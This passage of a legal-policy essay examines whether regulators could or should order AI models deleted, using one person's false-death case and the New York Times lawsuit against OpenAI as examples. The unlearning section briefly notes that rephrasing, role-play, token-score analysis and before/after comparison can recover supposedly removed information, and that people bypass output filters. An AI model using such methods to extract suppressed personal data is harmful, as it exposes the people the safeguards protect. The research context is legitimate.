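The second condition would have been hard for OpenAI to meet in Hanff's case, since one ordinary question was enough to bring up his career. An authority applying the Board's test to the ChatGPT of March 2023 would have struggled to call its model anonymous, at least for people with some public profile.

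The Board then considered models that a developer had trained unlawfully. If personal data remains in the model and the same company goes on to use it, the authority must judge how far the original breach affects the lawfulness of that use. If a different company uses the model, the authority should ask whether that company properly checked how the developer had trained it. Hanff runs Alibaba's Qwen models for his business, so this could apply to him. If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to its operation, and the unlawful training should not affect that operation.

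This differs from the American orders. Everalbum had to destroy its models because of how it had built them, and proof that they retained no user's face would not have changed that. In Europe, such proof could allow a developer to keep its model, although the developer could still be fined for the training.

The measures open to an authority under the Board's opinion include a fine, a temporary restriction, and erasure of the part of the dataset that the developer processed unlawfully. If erasing only that part is not possible, the authority may order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, depending on the facts and on whether the measure is proportionate. It may also consider whether the developer could correct the problem another way, such as by retraining the model. The opinion is guidance for authorities and not an order against anyone.

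### Erasing a model for a false statement

*Algorithms that Remember* (2018), which the legal scholar Lilian Edwards wrote with Michael Veale and Reuben Binns well before ChatGPT, argued that the law could classify some models as personal data. The paper pointed to attacks that recover training data from a finished model, or reveal whether a given person's data was used to train it, as evidence that training is not a one-way process. If a model were classified as personal data, people's rights over their data would apply to it.

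Edwards and Binns returned to the subject in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, which covers cases like Brian Hood's. They consider libel law a poor fit for false statements by chatbots because it differs from country to country and focuses on paying damages rather than preventing the next false statement. They think the rights to correction and erasure may protect people better, though researchers are still studying whether developers can technically comply.

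Together these arguments give Hanff's letter a better legal basis than his essay had. If the weights are personal data, and nobody can remove the false statement without removing everything else, then erasing the data means erasing the model. Both conditions are contestable, and the second is a technical claim that could be true of one model and false of another. Even if both hold, a regulator could decide that stopping the false answer is enough, since the answer is what harms the person concerned.

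A German court has accepted something like the first step in a copyright case. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court I ruled for GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, in a dispute over nine German songs. It held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that this was itself a copy, separate from any answer in which ChatGPT repeated them. The court ordered OpenAI to stop infringing and pay damages, but not to destroy the models. Song lyrics repeated word for word are also much easier to find in a model than a fact about Hanff.

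### Italy's case against OpenAI

In March 2023, the month Hanff published his essay, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. Its order, dated 30 March, gave as reasons that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data, that ChatGPT had no age checks and that some of its answers were inaccurate. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy.

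In April the Garante set conditions for ChatGPT's return to Italy. OpenAI had to explain its use of data, let people object to it, and give them a way to have false information corrected or, if correction was technically impossible, erased. ChatGPT was back by the end of the month. The authority had used its power to halt processing, which is a very strong one, and in about four weeks it got changes that it found acceptable for the time being.

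The investigation continued, and in December 2024 the Garante announced a fine of €15 million and ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying a proper legal basis, and had failed to report a data breach. The Garante passed the file to the Irish commission because OpenAI had by then set up its European headquarters in Dublin. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal.

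The Garante concluded that OpenAI had trained on personal data unlawfully, which is more or less Hanff's first premise, but it did not order the company to delete a model. For Hanff's purposes, that omission matters more than the appeal. The Garante had been willing to order the deletion of data in 2022, when it required the face recognition company Clearview AI to erase its data on people in Italy.

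### A power is not a duty

A regulator that can order a model deleted because its developer broke the law does not have to do so, though people who call for deletion often argue that it must. The EDPB describes regulators' powers as discretionary and expects them to choose measures that are "appropriate, necessary, and proportionate".

The EU's Court of Justice confirmed in September 2024 that a data protection authority need not use a corrective power after a breach if doing so is not necessary to put the problem right and enforce the law. In that case, an employee of a German savings bank had looked up a customer's data without permission, and the customer wanted the authority in Hesse to punish the bank. An authority must still make sure that the law is properly enforced, and a complainant can challenge its decision in court.

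Article 17 imposes a duty on the company to erase the complainant's personal data. Hanff may therefore have had a right to have his own data erased without having a right to have GPT-4 deleted.

As of December 2026, no authority or court appears to have ordered the deletion of a general-purpose language model, since such an order would have been major news. The New York Times has asked for one in its copyright case against OpenAI.

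In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR that would make a deletion order less likely. They would state expressly that a company may rely on its legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, unless people's own interests outweigh them. The EDPB already accepts that building a chatbot can serve a legitimate interest, so this would mostly strengthen a defence that OpenAI can raise today. People would also get an unconditional right to object to this use of their data.

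Another proposed change covers sensitive data, such as information on health or political opinions, that ends up in a model despite the developer's efforts to keep it out. The developer would have to remove the data, but if that took disproportionate effort, the law would explicitly allow the developer to block the data from the model's answers instead. The Commission would also narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for a company with no realistic means of identifying the person. Developers might use this to argue that model weights are not personal data.

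## Whether deletion is proportionate and can be carried out

An authority that can order deletion still has to decide whether the harm justifies destroying a whole model. The FTC's usual wording leaves little room for that decision because it covers any model built "in whole or in part" with the disputed data. Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, calls this a "no bad bytes" rule in *The Deletion Remedy* (2025). He points out that under such a rule, one unlawfully used 500-word blog post would be enough to require the deletion of OpenAI's models.

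He also calculates that Shakespeare's complete works come to about 1.18 million tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. That is about 0.000009% of the 13 trillion tokens on which OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4. If training on Shakespeare turned out to be illegal, the rule would require destroying a program that people also use to write code, translate and process documents, even though these uses depend little on Shakespeare.

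Disgorgement is supposed to take no more than the profit from the wrongdoing. Wilf-Townsend accepts that the FTC's early orders probably came close to this limit, but he worries about large general-purpose models and private lawsuits. A regulator can hold back when deletion would be excessive, but a private claimant has a strong incentive to threaten a company's main asset and settle for far more than the claim is worth.

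### What a court would weigh

Wilf-Townsend wants courts and agencies to ask four questions before they order deletion:

1. Roughly how much of the model's value comes from the unlawful data? If most of it does, deletion is likely to be appropriate.
2. If not, how culpable was the developer? Knowing or repeated violations can justify a harsher order, while an honest mistake about where data came from counts against one.
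3. Would the claimant suffer more if the model survived than the developer and the public would if it didn't?
4. Would a milder order, such as one requiring a filter, deal with the harm?

Wilf-Townsend compares the hardships to each side, as courts do when a landowner mistakenly builds slightly over a boundary. If the intrusion is small and removal would be expensive, courts usually let the building stand and make its owner pay for the land. They still weight the comparison in the neighbour's favour, and he would likewise weight it against the developer, because the developer has broken the law.

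Margot Kaminski, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2025, objects to the question about value. Deletion is attractive partly because it spares regulators from putting a price on lost privacy, and a test that starts with valuation could undo that advantage. Wilf-Townsend thinks a rough estimate is enough, since nobody needs an exact figure to see that one novel contributed little to GPT-4. A rough estimate works for extreme cases but helps much less when a developer further trains a general model on a small unlawful dataset to do one specialised job, which he admits would need care.

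### Illustration: one person's share of the training text

Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens, of which 10,000 (about 7,500 words) concern one person. That person's share of the training data is about 0.67 parts per billion. If proportionality were judged by this share, no one person's data could justify deleting the model, even if the developer had clearly broken the law.

Now suppose 100 million people are in the same position. At 10,000 tokens each, their data comes to one trillion tokens, or 6.7% of the total. (The true share would be lower, because this calculation counts a page about three people three times.) Each claim is as small as before, but a regulator who finds that the developer had no legal basis for using any of this data has to deal with all of it. Wilf-Townsend recognises the problem and suggests lawsuits that combine many people's claims.

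Counting tokens doesn't help judge whether deletion is proportionate for an invented fact like Hanff's death, which apparently appeared nowhere in the training text. The case for deletion therefore has to rest on the harm and the lack of a milder remedy.

Lee (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, separates orders that address how a developer built a model from orders that address what the model does in use, and compares the second kind to product recalls. A recall requires a recurring dangerous defect but not proof of wrongdoing, which would suit Hanff's essay better than disgorgement does. However, Kaminski explains in her review that recalls usually start with warning labels and minor repairs, and only later lead to refunds and a halt in production.

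### The New York Times's request

The New York Times has a much larger stake in the training text than any one person. In its complaint of December 2023, it asked a federal court to order the destruction of all GPT models and training sets that contain its work. Local News Matters pointed out that losing the training data along with the models would prevent OpenAI from rebuilding them. Under the Copyright Act, a court "may" order such destruction, so the judge could decline.

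The complaint's figures allow a rough estimate of the newspaper's share. According to Press Gazette, one dataset made up 22% of the training mix for GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, and Times content made up 1.23% of the sources in a public recreation of that dataset. OpenAI had built the dataset to favour high-quality text. If all sources were equally long, Times content from this dataset would make up about 0.27% of the mix (0.22 × 1.23%), not counting Times articles in the other datasets. That is about 30,000 times Shakespeare's estimated share of GPT-4, but still a small fraction of the whole.

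Wilf-Townsend has become more cautious about this case. His early draft, *Ordering Model Deletion* (2024), said that deletion here would probably be disproportionate and contrary to law. In a footnote to the 2025 article, he allows that deletion might be justified if OpenAI infringed copyright in huge portions of its training data. The two positions are compatible because copyrighted text makes up a large part of that data, and the Times's articles are only a small part of it.

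The case was still undecided in November 2026. Both sides had asked Judge Sidney Stein in September to rule without a trial, and the Justice Department had filed a brief supporting OpenAI, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that Stein allowed 56 outside groups, individuals and coalitions to file briefs on 6 November. The main question is whether training counts as fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. If it does, the Times loses its main ground for seeking destruction; otherwise, the case could go to trial in 2027.

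Even then, the Times would have to show that money could not repair the harm and that destruction would serve the public interest. OpenAI found only 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs, PPC Land reported. This suggests that ChatGPT seldom reproduces articles verbatim, but it does not address the Times's complaint that ChatGPT competes with its journalism.

Damages could also be very large. The news publishers are suing over 10.8 million works and want damages for each article, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). American law generally sets a minimum of $750 per infringed work, which would come to $8.1 billion if the court counted every article separately. The New York Times' *Redlined Third Amended Complaint* (2026) refers to billions of dollars in damages. It is unclear how hard the newspaper is still pressing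 for destruction.

### Illustration: a fine as a cost of business

Penalties under privacy law are usually much lighter than deletion. For the most serious breaches, the GDPR caps fines for large companies at 4% of worldwide annual turnover, or $400 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion.

Suppose this company's unlawfully trained model earns a profit of $1 billion a year, and a lawfully trained one would have earned $700 million. The company then gains an extra $300 million a year by breaking the law, so the largest possible fine would cancel 16 months of that gain. If the company expects only a 50% chance of that fine, the expected cost is $200 million, or eight months of the gain. If it could not have built a lawful model at all, its gain is the whole $1 billion a year, and it would earn back the maximum fine in less than five months.

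The main argument for deletion is that it ends the company's use of the model. A fine for past training, as Wilf-Townsend notes, leaves the company free to keep using the model, which can also help train its successors. With deletion, the regulator doesn't have to guess how large a fine would have deterred the company.

But deletion takes away only future profit. If the order comes after two years, the company in the example has already made its extra $600 million. OpenAI was promoting GPT-5.2 by late 2025, according to its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. Deleting the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models that Hanff named in 2023 would therefore probably cost it little today. An order would have to come quickly or cover later models to matter.

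Payments can also hurt a company more than the example suggests. Copyhype notes that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. That is almost four times the fine above. People whose privacy a company has violated rarely have that kind of leverage, because American courts often hesitate to put a dollar value on their loss. The argument that only deletion will deter companies is therefore more convincing in privacy cases than in copyright cases.

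### Five remedies compared

A regulator deciding about a model like GPT-4 could choose from these measures, alone or in combination.

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves | Cost | How to check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the model | The model and all its future answers | Past profits, other people's copies, and the training data unless the order covers it | The model's full value, including its value to users | Sworn statement and inspection, though neither rules out a hidden copy |
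| Retrain without the data | The data's influence on the new model | The old model, unless the developer deletes it, and the tendency to invent facts | A new training run, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars | Audit of the training data and records |
| Machine unlearning | Much of the model's ability to produce the chosen facts | Traces that someone may recover | Far less than retraining, but other abilities may suffer | No standard test exists |
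| Correct or filter answers | The false or private answers that the filter catches | The weights, and answers that slip through | Low, though a filter may block accurate answers too | Repeated test questions |
| Fine | Money | The model and its answers | Whatever the authority sets, up to the legal cap | Proof of payment |

Retraining is the most thorough way to remove data while keeping a product, but lawyers disagree about whether one person can demand it. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) cites legal scholars who think the GDPR's right to erasure supports such a request, and the French data protection authority, which says a company may in principle refuse because of the cost. A developer could save money by collecting erasure requests and leaving all the data they cover out of its next model. But the GDPR requires erasure without undue delay, and the old model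 would stay in use until the new one was ready.

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen data from a finished model without retraining it from scratch. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) explains that someone must first identify what to remove and collect examples of it. If a model falsely says that a person has died, the developer could presumably use those false answers as the examples. Unlearning would then have an advantage over retraining, which can only leave out text that exists.

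The results so far fall short of erasure. Developers mostly rely on approximate methods, which suppress information without guaranteeing its removal. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, describe two opposite failures. In Hanff's case, a model might stop answering "Who is Alexander Hanff?" but still name him when someone asks who campaigned against Phorm, or it might also lose what it had learned about Phorm. Peleg and colleagues propose a method that balanced the two failures better than competing methods on three models, but they argue that existing tests measure both unreliably.

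Deliberate attacks undermine unlearning more. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) warns that good scores on ordinary questions can give false security, because rephrased questions or role-play may still bring the information out. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports recovering targeted private information from the scores a model gives to possible next tokens, with no extra training and no access to its internal workings. Information about a whole person may be especially hard to remove. According to *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026), unlearning may change how a model retrieves facts without eliminating them, and this problem is worse when the target is an entity tied to many other facts.

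Unlearning can expose the person it is meant to protect. Grasshoff and colleagues report that someone who can question the model before and after the change can sometimes reconstruct the deleted data by comparing the answers.

Current unlearning methods cannot assure Hanff that no trace of him remains in the weights. If he only wants ChatGPT to stop telling strangers that he is dead, an unlearning method that works for ordinary questions may be enough, and so may a filter. Grasshoff and colleagues are sceptical of filters because filters leave the data in the model and people have found ways around them. They see filters mainly as an emergency measure for when everything else would be disproportionate.

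One advantage of filters is that outsiders can test them. If a regulator asks ChatGPT about Hanff 1,000 times and gets no false report of his death, it can be about 95% confident that the error rate for those questions is below 0.3% (the usual shortcut is to divide three by the number of trials). The result does not cover other wordings or later versions of the model, so the regulator would have to repeat the test. A court could also make the company pay each time the falsehood returns, as the Munich court did with Google, and let it choose the technical fix.

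### Copies that no order can reach

Deletion is most practical when one company keeps the model on its own computers and sells access to it, as OpenAI does with GPT-4. But Microsoft also sells products based on GPT models, so an order would probably have to bind Microsoft too. In *Algorithmic Disgorgement is Bad for Science and Society*, Straub (2023) asks how the FTC could be sure that a company had deleted everything, and doubts that it could reach copies held abroad.

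Other companies may also have built products on the model. Lee warns that deletion can badly harm these innocent businesses while barely affecting whoever broke the law. A hospital that uses a general model to summarise notes would lose that tool if the model were deleted because of a dispute over someone else's web pages.

Developers cannot recall model weights they have published. People have downloaded Meta's Llama models over a billion times, and many have adapted them into new models. Grasshoff and colleagues call these adapted models "models in the dark", because people who use or complain about them often cannot tell which earlier models they came from. Under the GDPR, a company that has made personal data public must take reasonable steps to tell other organisations using the data about an erasure request. This duty does not cover requests to correct false data, and nobody keeps a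 list of everyone who downloaded Llama.

An American court order generally binds only the parties to the case, so an order against Meta would not remove those copies. Nor would an order against Alibaba remove the Qwen models in Hanff's own office. Wilf-Townsend sees a dilemma, because deletion would do little for the claimant, but refusing it could reward a developer for spreading the model so widely that no order could work. He suggests damages as one possible answer.

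### Giving the model away

In December 2024 Hanff proposed that companies that train models illegally should instead have to put them in the public domain, because deleting the models would mean the environmental harm of training them had been for nothing. There is little independent commentary on the proposal. The newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As asked four chatbots about his article. All four disagreed with him, and two noted that he accepts that the GDPR gives no explicit power to order such a release. Chatbot answers are weak evidence, but some of their objections are sound.

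The environmental argument is based on the wrong energy use. By the time a regulator acts, the developer has already used the electricity for training, and keeping the model recovers none of it. Deletion itself uses almost no energy. The further energy use comes from training a replacement, so releasing the model helps the environment only if somebody trains one fewer model as a result. A company that has just had to give its best model to competitors has a strong reason to train a better one. Wider use of the free model would also consume energy.

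Straub, a computer scientist, had made a similar proposal in June 2023 for other reasons. He observes that the American financial regulator does not burn the money when it takes a trader's illegal profits. Releasing the model would let researchers benefit from it, and might deter companies more than deletion does, because release helps their rivals. The offender could keep using the model but would lose the advantage of exclusive access.

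Straub would remove personal data from the training set before releasing it, and withhold the set if that proved impossible. He thinks the model could generally still be released. This works if the weights contain no personal data, but the case for deletion often depends on the claim that they do. If they do, releasing the model would give everyone a copy of data the developer should not have used, and no later order could get it back.

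For someone in Hanff's position, releasing the model's weights to the public could be worse than no order. While OpenAI runs the model, it can filter out a false obituary, and a court can penalise the company if the filter fails. Once the weights are public, any computer running them can produce the same obituary, and neither Hanff nor OpenAI can stop it.
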